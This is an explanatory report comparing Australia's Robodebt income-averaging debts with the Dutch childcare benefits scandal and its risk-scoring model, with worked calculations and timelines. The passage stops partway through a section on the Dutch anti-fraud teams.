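# Automated welfare decisions in Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

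## What were Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

Robodebt is the common name for an Australian government scheme that, between 2015 and 2019, raised debts against current and former welfare recipients suspected of under-reporting their wages while on benefits. The government estimated many of these debts by income averaging, which means dividing a person's annual income by 26 and treating the result as their earnings in each fortnight. The estimates were often wrong, and the method had no basis in social security law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, put the eventual refunds at A$746 million for some 381,000 people. These figures come from the overview to its final report, which the news site Tasmanian Times (2023) reprinted as *Report*.

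In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), the tax administration reclaimed childcare benefit from parents between the mid-2000s and 2019. Officials often demanded back a full year's benefit because a parent had left part of the childcare costs unpaid or could not document the payment, and they labelled many of these parents fraudsters. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

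Computers did different work in the two countries. Australia automated the calculation of the debt: if the recipient supplied nothing better, software produced the amount. The Netherlands automated part of the choice of whom to check. From 2013 a risk classification model, a self-learning program that scored applications by their estimated risk of being incorrect, helped pick out cases for a closer look. Officials then went through those cases by hand, and the debt came from their decisions and from very strict rules. (SyRI, the Dutch data-linking system that a court struck down in 2020, was a separate system.)

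### An Australian payment, fortnight by fortnight

Of the people Robodebt affected, 75% had claimed Newstart Allowance, then the main payment for the unemployed, or Youth Allowance, a payment for young people. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, calculated this figure in an article for Austaxpolicy.

Newstart payments fell as a recipient's earnings rose. The website YourLifeChoices listed the rates for the later Robodebt years in *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* (2017). A single person aged 22 or over without children received $538.80 a fortnight and could earn $104 without losing any of it. Each dollar earned between $104 and $254 reduced the payment by 50 cents, and each dollar above that reduced it by 60 cents. Someone who earned $354 in a fortnight therefore lost $135 ($75 plus $60) and received $403.80, setting aside the credits that let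 some people keep a little more. If she had no work in the next fortnight, her payment returned to $538.80.

The test worked only if people declared their earnings as they went along. Services Australia, which now runs the payments, still requires a report every two weeks, even when the amount is $0. Someone who leaves out wages is paid too much and can end up owing the difference, so overpayments did occur and the government had a legitimate interest in finding them. But reporting correctly was difficult. The Royal Commission pointed out that many recipients had irregular earnings and that employers' pay periods often did not match the fortnight used for the payment.

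Under the Social Security Act 1991, entitlement depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight. The period was chosen so that someone who earned little or nothing in a given two weeks would get help in those two weeks. Earnings from six months earlier or later did not matter, so an annual total is an awkward basis for working out what that person should have received.

The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran the payments through Centrelink, the service that recipients dealt with, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and the law. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) held the income figures that employers reported for their staff.

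Since 2004, DHS had been checking its own records against those figures through data matching, which means comparing two agencies' records to find discrepancies. A discrepancy is a reason to ask the person about it, but there may be an innocent explanation. For example, if someone worked from July to December and claimed benefits from January to June, the ATO will have a record of their wages for the year and Centrelink will have almost no declared earnings, yet they may owe nothing.

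The older practice made some allowance for this. Richard Glenn described it in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), his investigation report as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. Data matching found roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. DHS ranked them by risk and investigated about 20,000 of the highest-risk ones, because it could not afford the staff to do more. A compliance officer reviewed the file and contacted the recipient. If they could not settle the matter, the officer got detailed pay information from the employer.

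Robodebt was an attempt to pursue all the remaining discrepancies. DHS had been storing its matched data since 2010–11, and in early 2015 it proposed to review every discrepancy from that year onwards. For 2016–17 it expected to carry out about 783,000 interventions, nearly forty times the previous annual number. It could do this only by removing the staff work from each case. Glenn explained that DHS would stop using its powers to request information from employers, the system would send the letters automatically, and recipients would enter their own figures online.

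The Netherlands had to choose whom to check. Australia did too before 2015, but Robodebt largely removed the need to choose.

### The savings in the 2015 budget

The Liberal-National Coalition won office in September 2013 with budget control and debt reduction second on its list of priorities. In July 2014 the social services minister, Kevin Andrews, proposed a government-wide strategy for recovering money that members of the public owed the state. His successor, Scott Morrison, told an interviewer in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". According to the Royal Commission, Department of Human Services employees worked out the essentials of Robodebt in this political climate and sent them to ministers in February 2015.

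The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred to it by the Royal Commission, reports that the Cabinet committee on spending approved the package containing Robodebt on 25 March 2015. The package was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The government announced it in May and expected it to save $1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from the income-matching measure that began Robodebt. That measure started from 866,857 possible overpayments in three financial years.

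The same package paid for federal police officers to join a taskforce against welfare fraud, and the Royal Commission noted that the two measures "were often, and not coincidentally, mentioned in the same breath". The evidence before the Commission was that fraud in the welfare system was minuscule. The large number in the budget rested instead on an assumption that hundreds of thousands of unexamined discrepancies must contain many debts. That assumption was doubtful from the start, because the 20,000 or so cases that DHS had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money.

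### A Dutch benefit paid in advance

Dutch childcare benefit (*kinderopvangtoeslag*) was introduced in 2005 and covers part of what parents pay for childcare. The amount depends on their income for the whole year, which isn't known until the year ends, so parents estimate it and receive an advance. Michiel van Nispen (2024), presenting the findings of a parliamentary inquiry into Dutch anti-fraud policy, counted these advances among the design mistakes behind the misery, because they exposed people to large financial risks.

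Suppose, using invented figures, that a parent expects to earn €25,000 and receives €700 a month based on that estimate. She then gets more hours at work and earns €32,000 that year, which entitles her to only €620 a month. When the tax administration settles the final amount, she owes €80 for each of the twelve months, or €960, although she has done nothing wrong and has already spent the money on childcare. If her income had fallen instead, she would have been due a supplement.

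Some reclaiming is therefore a normal part of the system, and it continues. Accountancy Vanmorgen (2026), a trade news site, reported that at the start of 2025, 177,000 households had owed at least €50 in allowances for more than 27 months. That count covers all four Dutch allowances, which help with childcare, rent, health insurance and the general costs of children. The scandal stood out for the size of the demands and the grounds for them. Under what this report calls the all-or-nothing rule, a parent who could not show that she had paid all her childcare costs could lose the whole year's allowance, not just the part she had failed to document.

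As in Australia, one department set the policy and another demanded repayment. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment decided the benefit's eligibility rules, calculation method and budget. The Ministry of Finance awarded, paid and reclaimed the benefit through the part of the tax administration known here as the Benefits Office (*Toeslagen*).

The Benefits Office worked under a general law on income-dependent allowances, the Awir, also from 2005. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch bills and houses the country's highest court for benefit disputes, had recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused. According to *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), or "Unprecedented Injustice", it reasoned that the Benefits Office had so many payments to make that it had to run like a machine, and exceptions would disrupt its work.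 This report, by the Dutch parliament's Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, is the main official account of how ministers and top officials handled the affair.

### The "Bulgarian fraud" and what followed

In its first years, until 2011, the Dutch Benefits Office had inadequate computer systems and checked applications only after paying benefits, sometimes up to five years later. As a result, honest parents received corrections late and fraud was easier to commit.

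In the spring of 2013 the Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect Dutch rent and healthcare allowances. The case did not involve childcare benefit, but the outcry changed how all the allowances were treated. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister in charge of the tax administration, went to the Benefits Office with two of its senior managers and told staff that they wanted a harder line on fraud. He promised parliament more checks before payment and warned that well-meaning citizens might feel the effects. In June the cabinet set up a ministerial committee on fraud, chaired by Prime Minister Mark Rutte.

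That year the tax administration also created the CAF (*Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators*), anti-fraud teams whose official targets were the middlemen who organised large-scale fraud, but whose cases also caught parents who used the childcare agencies under suspicion. The Ministry of Finance gave the Benefits Office €25 million for extra supervision, on condition that it earned the sum back every year by paying out less money in error. The parliamentary committee found that management used this figure to guide its decisions until 2019. The sum was much smaller than Australia's $1.7 billion, but it created a similar incentive, since in both countries the checks had to pay for themselves.

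The Benefits Office treated Dutch parents harshly before 2013 and before it used the risk model. The parliamentary committee described how, in the years before the Bulgarian case, the office stopped the benefit of whole groups of parents at suspect childcare agencies, then demanded all of it back over incomplete payments. Coalition agreements in 2010 and 2012 had also toughened fraud policy. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* attributes the false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of parents to the algorithm and its use of nationality. The Dutch data protection authority established in 2020 that there had been discrimination, but no version of the model could by itself turn a missing receipt into a debt for a full year.

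### Who has to prove what

Two terms help in comparing the cases. The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence, with the risk of losing if it is missing. A default decision is the outcome that applies when nobody supplies information or intervenes. The default decision goes against the person who carries the burden of proof.

In Australia, DHS launched the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), the online version of Robodebt, in 2016. It asked recipients to confirm or correct the ATO's figures. If a recipient did not respor left gaps, the system used averaged income by default, as Glenn described. An unanswered letter could therefore lead directly to a debt, whereas under the old procedure a compliance officer would have had more work to do first.

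Dutch parents had to show that they had used and paid for the childcare, and those with incomplete files could lose the whole year's benefit. An official made that decision, but parents were in much the same position as Australian recipients, because the decision went against them if they could not produce the documents.

### Dates

In Australia:

- March to May 2015: a Cabinet committee approves the scheme and the government announces it in the budget.
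- July 2015: after a pilot, DHS staff begin to apply by hand the approach that the software will later automate.
- September 2016: DHS rolls out the OCI in full and is soon sending 20,000 notices a week.
- January to April 2017: amid heavy press criticism DHS pauses the OCI to change it, and resumes after the Ombudsman's report.
- September to November 2019: the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, finds that averaged income alone cannot establish a debt, and the government stops relying on it.
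- May 2020: the government announces refunds.
- 7 July 2023: the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) delivers its report, with 57 recommendations.
- 11 March 2026: the National Anti-Corruption Commission, as it announced in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), finds serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people it investigated.

In the Netherlands:

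- 2005: childcare benefit and the Awir begin.
- 2013: the Bulgarian fraud becomes public, and the tax administration sets up the CAF and introduces the risk classification model.
- August 2017: the National Ombudsman publishes a report on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in a single CAF case.
- October 2019: the Council of State, as the highest court for benefit disputes, abandons the all-or-nothing rule.
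- November 2019: a government advisory committee concludes that the Benefits Office had treated the parents in that CAF case with institutional bias.
- December 2020: the parliamentary committee publishes *Ongekend onrecht*.
- January 2021: Rutte sends parliament the cabinet's response, the *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), and the cabinet resigns.

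## How did averaging a year's income create debts in Australia?

Robodebt averaged a recipient's income when the recipient supplied nothing better, which was usually the case. By 27 January 2017, according to DHS's own figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had been through the OCI. The Royal Commission cited these figures in the overview to its report, which is reprinted in a legal blog post, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). In his report as Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program*, Manthorpe (2021) counted 525,648 debts that relied on averaging over the life of the scheme, about 70% of all the debts it raised.

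### From a tax record to a letter

DHS started with pay-as-you-go (PAYG) data, the income totals that employers report to the ATO for each financial year (July to June). If a worker's total did not match what she had declared while on benefits, DHS sent her a letter asking her to explain the difference online.

Matching could go wrong before any averaging began. Manthorpe's 2019 report on how DHS had carried out Glenn's recommendations describes "Mr A", who had a disability and had never worked. He got a letter about his employment income, apparently because a relative with a job lived at the same address. A compliance officer told his carer that Mr A should ask the relative's employer for documents showing that the income wasn't his. He kept getting reminders, and DHS admitted only after the Ombudsman's office investigated that its staff should have referred the case as a suspected anomaly.

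An ordinary letter gave a gross wage and the period of work stated by the employer. Employers did not have to be more precise than the financial year, so the period was often July to June even for someone who had worked only a few months. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Glenn found that DHS's early letters did not mention averaging or include the compliance team's phone number, and that the 21 days allowed for a reply were not always fair. DHS had left the number out on purpose. The Royal Commission found that the staff who set up the system had received "behavioural insights" and wanted to make people respond online.

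DHS sent the letters to whatever postal address or online government account it had on file. The wages could be five years old, so former recipients might well have moved or stopped checking the account. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Before it automated anything, DHS therefore had good reason to expect that most recipients would never send the fortnightly figures it needed.

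People who answered truthfully could also have their income averaged. Some logged on, saw the correct employer and annual total, and confirmed them as the letter had asked. DHS did not warn them that the system would then spread the total evenly over the period the employer had stated and might raise a debt from the result.

### The calculation

The system divided the wages by the number of fortnights in the employer's stated period, which for a full year is 26. For each fortnight in which the person had received a benefit, it worked out how much someone with the averaged income should have had. If DHS had paid more than that, the excess counted as an overpayment. For a full year, the debt is:

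$$D=\sum_{t}\max\left(0,\;P_t-E\left(\frac{Y}{26}\right)\right)$$

Here *D* is the debt, *Y* is the year's wages, *P* is the benefit DHS paid in fortnight *t*, and *E* is the entitlement at a given fortnightly income. The sum runs over the fortnights on benefit. (DHS's system had further rules for people's varied circumstances, which the formula leaves out.)

The entitlement depends on the income test. At the Newstart rates of September 2017, which the previous section described, a single person without children who earned *y* dollars in a fortnight was entitled to:

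$$E(y)=\begin{cases}538.80 & y\le 104\\[2pt] 538.80-0.50\,(y-104) & 104<y\le 254\\[2pt] \max\bigl(0,\;463.80-0.60\,(y-254)\bigr) & y>254\end{cases}$$

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on Newstart with no earnings. She correctly reports $0 each fortnight. If the September 2017 rates apply throughout, DHS pays her $538.80 a fortnight, or $7,004.40 in all, and she owes nothing.

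Her employer has reported $26,000 for the financial year. Averaging assigns $1,000 of this to each fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work. The first $104 has no effect on her payment, the next $150 reduces it by $75, and the remaining $746 reduces it by $447.60. The total reduction is $522.60, so the system calculates that she should have received $16.20 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the false debt is $522.60 × 13 = $6,793.80, or 97% of what DHS paid her.

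If the employer had given her dates as July to December, the system would have divided the same $26,000 across 13 fortnights. It would have counted $2,000 in each fortnight she worked and nothing in the fortnights she was on benefit, so she would have had no debt. A debt of nearly $7,000 could therefore depend on how carefully an employer had filled in two dates on a tax form, at a time when nobody expected those dates to affect a welfare payment.

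The example resembles the case of Deanna Amato, whose court challenge led the government to concede in 2019 that the method was unlawful. She told the Royal Commission that she had worked full-time for the first six months of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed Austudy, a student payment. The system averaged her wages over the whole year. Peter Whiteford quotes this testimony in his Austaxpolicy article.

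The program was simple enough that its designers could have seen the problem. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, compare it with machine-learning systems, which tend to be less predictable, and argue that its harms were entirely predictable from the outset. This seems right, because anyone who worked through the case of a single recipient with a six-month job would have found the error.

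Glenn had been less critical of the arithmetic. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) quotes his finding that the OCI was "capable of accurately calculating the debt". This is true if recipients enter what they earned in each fortnight, because the program then applies the income test to real figures. If the program uses an average instead, the same arithmetic can produce a debt for someone who was paid correctly.

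### Recipients who were on benefit all year

Averaging can produce a badly wrong debt even for someone who was on benefit for all 26 fortnights, even though she earned none of her wages while off benefit.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 every second fortnight and nothing in between. She declares her wages correctly except in one fortnight, when she forgets. DHS pays her $538.80 that fortnight when it should have paid her nothing, so she owes that amount. Her declared wages also fall short of the ATO's total of $26,000, so DHS sends her a letter. If she doesn't reply, the system assumes she earned $1,000 every fortnight. It finds an overpayment of $522.60 in each of the 13 fortnights without work and in the one she forgot, for a total of $7,316.40, more than 13 times what she owes.

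At an income of $1,000, she should also have received $16.20 in each of the 12 fortnights when she declared her wages and received no benefit. Even if DHS credited her with that money, the debt would fall only to $7,122.

This happens because a payment cannot fall below zero. At these rates, Newstart stops once a person earns $1,027 in a fortnight, and anything she earns above that in the same fortnight does not reduce her benefit further. Averaging moves the surplus into fortnights when she did not work, where it cancels almost the whole payment. If payments could go negative, averaging would have worked slightly in her favour, because earning $2,000 in one fortnight would reduce her benefit by $1,122.60, while earning $1,000 in each of two fortnights would reduce it by $1,045.20 in total.

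Averaging sometimes favours the recipient. Someone who fails to declare $208 in one fortnight and earns nothing in the next owes $52, but averaging gives $104 a fortnight, which falls within the income-free area and produces no debt. At the rates used here, such errors cannot exceed an average of $77.40 a fortnight, compared with the $522.60 errors in the examples above.

In 2018 DHS tested a flyer that made the effect of averaging look minor. At the Ombudsman's suggestion, the flyer included an example, which Manthorpe's 2019 report reproduces. "Susan" earned $3,300 over three fortnights on Newstart. She had to repay $1,015 if DHS averaged her earnings to $1,100 a fortnight, and $995 if it used the real amounts of $2,000, $800 and $500. A reader could reasonably have decided that the $20 difference wasn't worth a search for old payslips. The example leaves out what Susan had declared and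 what DHS had paid her. A single person on the September 2017 rates who had declared none of these wages would owe $1,616.40 with averaging and $1,164 with the real earnings, a difference of more than $450.

### How steady were recipients' earnings?

These examples would be rare exceptions if most recipients had earned about the same amount every fortnight. Whiteford's expert report for the Royal Commission tested whether they had, using DSS data on people who received social security between 2010–11 and 2018–19. The data covered Newstart, Youth Allowance, Austudy and the two Parenting Payments (one for single parents, one for parents with partners). Recipients of these payments made up around 91% of the people whose cases DHS reviewed between 2016 and 2019.

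Between 20% and 40% of people on Newstart and Youth Allowance had earnings while on benefit. Whiteford reported in Austaxpolicy that, among recipients with income, less than 3% on the youth payments, around 5% on Newstart and Austudy, and between 5% and 10% on the Parenting Payments had a stable income over the financial year. Most of the others had large variations. More than 90% had periods when their income was over $100 a fortnight above or below their average, and more than 80% had periods when it differed by over $200.

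Many people also moved on and off benefits during the year. Roughly 780,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015–16. About 500,000 joined during the year and 325,000 left. Each of these moves could produce a case like the first worked example, in which averaging counted wages earned outside the benefit period as income within it.

These figures do not give the number of false debts. A person with uneven earnings may still have failed to declare some of them, and some variation does not distort an annual calculation. For example, if someone's earnings move between $400 and $800 a fortnight, each extra dollar reduces that fortnight's payment by 60 cents, so the highs and lows cancel out over the year as long as DHS counts both. The records may also contain some errors if they depend on what recipients declared. But if recipients' wages were in fact steady, misreporting would have to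 be extraordinarily widespread to produce these figures. Australian Bureau of Statistics data cited by Whiteford also show that about 53% of casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual jobs. One measure, the Working Credit, let people keep more of their benefit when they picked up irregular work. Averaging was most likely to produce a false debt for people who had taken the work these measures encouraged. Whiteford told ANU Reporter that when he warned about the method in 2017, he had thought "they can't possibly have done that".

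Services Australia later relied on the same fact to find the debts it had to refund. DHS had never recorded which debts relied on averaging, so from November 2019 staff had to check the files by hand. According to Manthorpe, they began with debts in which at least 90% of the fortnights showed identical consecutive earnings, because real earnings rarely follow that pattern. In May 2020 the government put the number of averaged debts at about 470,000, and by August the count had risen by more than 55,000.

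### The recovery fee and debt collection

DHS added a 10% "recovery fee" to many of the debts. For the woman who worked from July to December, the fee would be $679.38, raising her false debt to $7,473.18.

When DHS launched the OCI, the system added the fee automatically. The notices did not properly explain why, or mention that DHS could remove it if the recipient had a reasonable excuse. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone had considered the grounds for charging it. Because the fee was a penalty, DHS needed compelling evidence that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. Later internal legal advice seems to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report something, which would make the same estimate proof of both the debt and the offence.

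In early 2017 DHS stopped adding the fee automatically. It came to presume that anyone who made contact before it raised the debt had a reasonable excuse, and it charged the fee only to people who did not go online, phone or respond to its calls. Manthorpe's 2019 report shows that the changes reduced the share of debts with a fee. Between July 2016 and January 2017, DHS applied 97,596 fees to 136,722 debts, or about 71%. Between February 2017 and October 2018, it applied 92,830 fees to 253,394 debts, or about 37%.

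People who already had a fee got less help. Glenn had recommended that DHS reconsider the fee whenever someone contacted it about an OCI debt. DHS instead sent 114,653 letters explaining that recipients could ask for a review. Only 4,857 people got in touch, and 707 of them asked for a review. Manthorpe accepted that DHS had met the recommendation but considered its approach narrower than Glenn had intended. He also noted that DHS had sent the letters by ordinary mail and email to people who might have moved.

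DHS then began recovering the money by deducting instalments from the payments of people still on benefits. Former recipients had to agree to a repayment arrangement. If they did not respond, DHS could refer the debt to collectors and take any tax refund they were due. In many of the cases reported in the press in late 2016 and early 2017, people first heard of the debt from a collector.

### From the pilot to the last version

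*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Services Australia's guide for staff who answer customers' questions, lists the names the scheme had after its pilot. The dates and numbers below come from Manthorpe's two reports.

| Version | Start | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Early 2015 | Staff tested the approach in two stages on 2,600 people with debts from 2010–11 to 2012–13 |
| PAYG Manual Intervention Process | July 2015 | Staff worked through about 100,000 discrepancies by hand, following the steps planned for the software |
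| Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) | July 2016 for 1,000 cases, full rollout from September 2016 | Recipients answered online and the system calculated the debt |
| Employment Income Confirmation (EIC) | February 2017 | A more usable online system, with clearer letters and more help from staff |
| Check and Update Past Income (CUPI) | October 2018 | New screens that explained averaging and warned people before they accepted it |

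Averaging remained the fallback in every version of the scheme until November 2019, when the government stopped relying solely on it. Between versions, DHS mostly changed how it contacted people and what it told them.

The OCI had the most faults. DHS rolled it out without properly evaluating the pilot or the manual phase, and without testing the screens on users. The Royal Commission found that the system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. The system could also count the same wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name in the two sets of records. These errors could further raise an income that averaging had already inflated.

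Under the EIC, DHS put its helpline number on the first page of the letter and mentioned the possibility of a debt earlier. Before raising a debt against someone who had not replied, DHS needed confirmation that the letter had arrived, and a compliance officer had to try phoning the person at least twice. An internal DHS procedure, *LEX45328*, lists situations in which the system had to hand a case to staff, such as when the recipient had no access to payslips and bank statements or disagreed with the system's estimate of their gross pay.

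Manthorpe gives the example of "Mr B", whom DHS emailed in May 2017 and reminded twice. In April 2018 an officer phoned, encouraged him to get his bank statements and offered him more time. He declined and accepted the ATO's figures. When the debt notice arrived, he changed his mind and uploaded the statements. DHS then reassessed the debt and charged no fee. This was much fairer than sending a letter without a phone number. But it still depended on Mr B understanding why his bank statements mattered, and DHS did not explain in the EIC letter that it would average his income or how this could affect the debt.

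CUPI dealt with part of this problem. Recipients who chose not to provide payslips or bank statements saw an explanation of averaging on screen and were asked to confirm their choice. CUPI also let people close a case by correcting the dates they had worked. This would have removed the false debt of the woman in the first worked example, which came entirely from the wrong dates, but it would not have helped the woman who worked every second fortnight, because her job did last all year. By the time Manthorpe reported in April 2019, DHS had sent more than a million letters under the older systems without an adequate explanation of averaging.

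### How many people DHS reviewed

The manual phase that began in July 2015 covered about 100,000 discrepancies, roughly five times as many as DHS staff had previously reviewed in a year. This first large increase came from accepting ATO data as proof when recipients did not answer, not from the online system, which had not yet handled any cases. Before 2015, staff had averaged ATO data only as a last resort.

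The online system then raised the numbers much further. DHS opened 225,588 new reviews between July 2016 and April 2017, or about 22,600 a month, according to its monthly data, summarised in Manthorpe's 2019 report. That average includes the small initial release and the pause in early 2017, so it is well below the peak of 20,000 letters a week. The scheme grew after the scandal of early 2017. From May 2017 to August 2018 DHS opened 673,524 new reviews, or about 42,000 a month, so it was opening as many in two weeks as it had once carried out in a year.

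Computerworld, citing Glenn's investigation, reported that the new system did not produce significantly more discrepancies than the manual process. DHS was, however, pursuing more of them, and from more years. The original measure covered 2010–11 to 2012–13, and two later budget updates extended it to 2017–18.

Many of these discrepancies did not involve a debt. In early 2018 DHS tested a tool that estimated the size of a debt before anyone contacted the recipient. In a trial of 2,155 cases, it correctly identified 93% of the discrepancies that turned out to involve no debt. DHS began using the tool in July 2018, and by December it had closed about 67,000 cases without sending a letter. Earlier recipients who owed nothing had to respond to a letter to prove it, or risk a debt based on averaged income.

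The online system still needed staff. DHS took on 500 temporary workers to help with compliance in September 2017 and another 1,000 in early 2018. From February 2018, they and other staff also worked through the backlog of people who had received a letter but had not replied or had not finished the process, reaching 8,000 cases a week from May.

This backlog makes it hard to trust a reassuring drop in the share of debts that DHS corrected. Up to April 2017, DHS reduced or cancelled about 16% of the debts it raised (22,666 against 139,613). From May 2017 to August 2018 it did so for about 8% (16,448 against 211,347), in line with its other compliance programs. Manthorpe saw the drop as evidence that DHS's changes had reduced the risk of demanding too much, and better selection of cases may well have helped. But DHS normally corrected a debt only when the recipient came forward with better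 information, and by 2018 it was raising a larger share of its debts against people who had already failed to respond to a letter. Those people were likely to have few debts corrected, whether or not the debts were right.

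## How did the Dutch tax office choose which parents to investigate?

The Benefits Office could not check every childcare benefit application by hand. It picked some parents from a monthly run of the risk classification model and investigated others because they used a childcare agency that its anti-fraud staff distrusted. People listed in FSV, the tax administration's register of suspected fraudsters, could also face extra scrutiny. Officials could take away a parent's benefit without using the risk model, which is the algorithm people usually mean when they say that an algorithm caused the scandal.

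### The monthly risk scores

Alexandra van Huffelen, the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, explained the model to parliament in November 2021 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). Benefits Office staff built it in 2013 for rent and childcare allowances. They used it from April that year until November 2019, when the office moved its reviewers to a growing backlog of objections and complaints. Management abandoned it for good in July 2020 because it did not comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

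Before each monthly payment, the office's computers drafted decisions that included any changes parents had made to details such as their income or hours of childcare. Staff loaded these drafts into the model, together with data such as the number of people registered at the applicant's address. The model then gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

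Reviewers checked the applications with the highest scores, but it is less clear how many. *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), contains two accounts. One employee told the authority that reviewers received the top 100 applications. The tax office also said that they checked every application scoring above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that. Van Huffelen wrote that the number depended on how many reviewers were available.

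A high score did not always lead to a check. The office left out applications in which nothing had changed, those it had recently checked, and those where a check would interfere with a pending objection. Reviewers could not see the scores of the applications they received. They compared each application with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something looked wrong.

In the meantime, a new applicant received nothing, sometimes for several months. A parent already on benefit kept her old amount, and the office held back only the increase she asked for. Staff used the model only for these advances, not for the final settlement after the year ended.

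The office wanted to catch excessive advances before they grew into large debts, which was a reasonable aim for a benefit paid on estimates. But Van Huffelen conceded that the checks themselves often led to large reclaims, because a small mistake could severely affect a parent's entitlement. She also acknowledged that parents' documents sometimes went missing and that the office wrongly corrected benefits when it failed to record evidence properly.

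### How income and nationality raised a score

The model used several dozen indicators. For childcare benefit, these included the type of care, the distance between home and the provider, income, existing benefit debts, the parent's age, the number of children and whether the parent had a partner. Staff proposed most of the indicators in 2013 and kept the ones that helped separate correct applications from incorrect ones.

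The office trained the model on thousands of past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. The software looked for values that were more common among the incorrect ones. For example, if parents who lived more than 10 kilometres from their childcare provider made more mistakes, that distance could become a threshold. Training produced a scorecard of points. An indicator that separated correct from incorrect applications well got a large weight, and some values lowered the score. The office applied this scorecard to every application until it retrained the model.

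Low income could count more than once, because it was an indicator itself and also affected another indicator, the parent's contribution (the part of the childcare bill that the benefit did not cover). Parents on low incomes received the largest benefits, so they tended to pay small contributions. Van Huffelen said the contribution often weighed heavily because staff had found more errors among parents who paid little. A rule that adds points for small contributions will tend to add points for low income, even if its designers do not intend this.

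In late 2019 the Benefits Office described the people with the 1,000 highest childcare scores to a government advisory committee. The over-represented groups were people in urban areas, people without Dutch nationality, families with an income below €20,000, single parents, and parents with several children in care, many hours of care or a long journey to it. Van Huffelen attributed part of the pattern to the design of the benefit, because people with low incomes received the largest payments, but she did not rule out bias. The description covers only the highest scorers, and the office did not check all of them.

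The model recorded whether applicants had Dutch nationality, but not which foreign nationality they held. Dutch citizens with a second passport counted as Dutch, while applicants without Dutch nationality received a higher risk score. According to Van Huffelen, the office included the indicator partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because staff had found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality, who sometimes struggled with the process. The deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator as early as 2013. After hearing the office's explanation, he concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in their effects.

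It is hard to tell how much nationality affected the final score. The director of the Benefits Office told the regulator that nationality alone was never enough for a high score. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two possible answers for nationality were nine points apart, but that gap means little without the points for the other indicators. The office removed the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, after it had stopped improving the predictions.

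### Learning from earlier checks

The first training examples came mostly from applications that staff had chosen to check by hand, which can distort the results. If staff had picked only the most suspicious-looking foreign applicants but a more ordinary mix of Dutch ones, foreign applicants would have seemed more error-prone than they were. The office later added cases that the model had selected, so the office kept collecting evidence about the kinds of people the model already flagged. It also added some randomly chosen applications, which help to correct this problem.

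Random selection does not help if staff mark correct applications as incorrect. Suppose, using invented figures, that they check 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applicants, and that 100 people in each group have claimed too much. Of the 900 in each group who claimed correctly, 5% of the Dutch applicants and 20% of the foreign ones fail to send the right papers, perhaps because they misunderstand a letter in Dutch. If reviewers treat missing papers as errors, they will mark 145 Dutch applications and 280 foreign ones as incorrect. A model trained on these results will treat foreign applicants as almost twice as risky, although the same number in each group claimed too much.

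The Dutch Ministry of Finance reported that the nationality indicator's weight in the model fell over the years as the training data came to include more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. Van Huffelen thought that clearer guidance, some of it in other languages, might have contributed to this. If better instructions can make a group look less risky, the model was probably measuring, at least in part, difficulty with the paperwork rather than a tendency to commit fraud.

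Retraining reduced the weight the model gave to nationality and eventually led the office to drop it, which counts against the idea that the model simply became more and more prejudiced. But Van Huffelen reported no similar decline for income or the parent's contribution, so the model could have kept selecting poor families for checks more often after nationality was dropped.

The office was slow to look for such effects. It evaluated how the software worked, how staff handled the cases and what the checks yielded, but it did not properly examine the results as a whole until late 2019. Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* (2021), the assessment of the model's privacy risks, dates from March 2021, more than a year after the model went out of use.

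### The CAF teams and suspect agencies

A CAF investigation started with a childcare agency or another suspected organiser of fraud. The national CAF brought together several branches of the tax administration, and the Benefits Office's fraud and supervision teams handled the benefit cases labelled CAF. These teams received tips from the police, municipal health services and other parts of the tax administration. A tip might be that a childminder's hours didn't add up, or that several people's benefit accounts were being used from one IP address.

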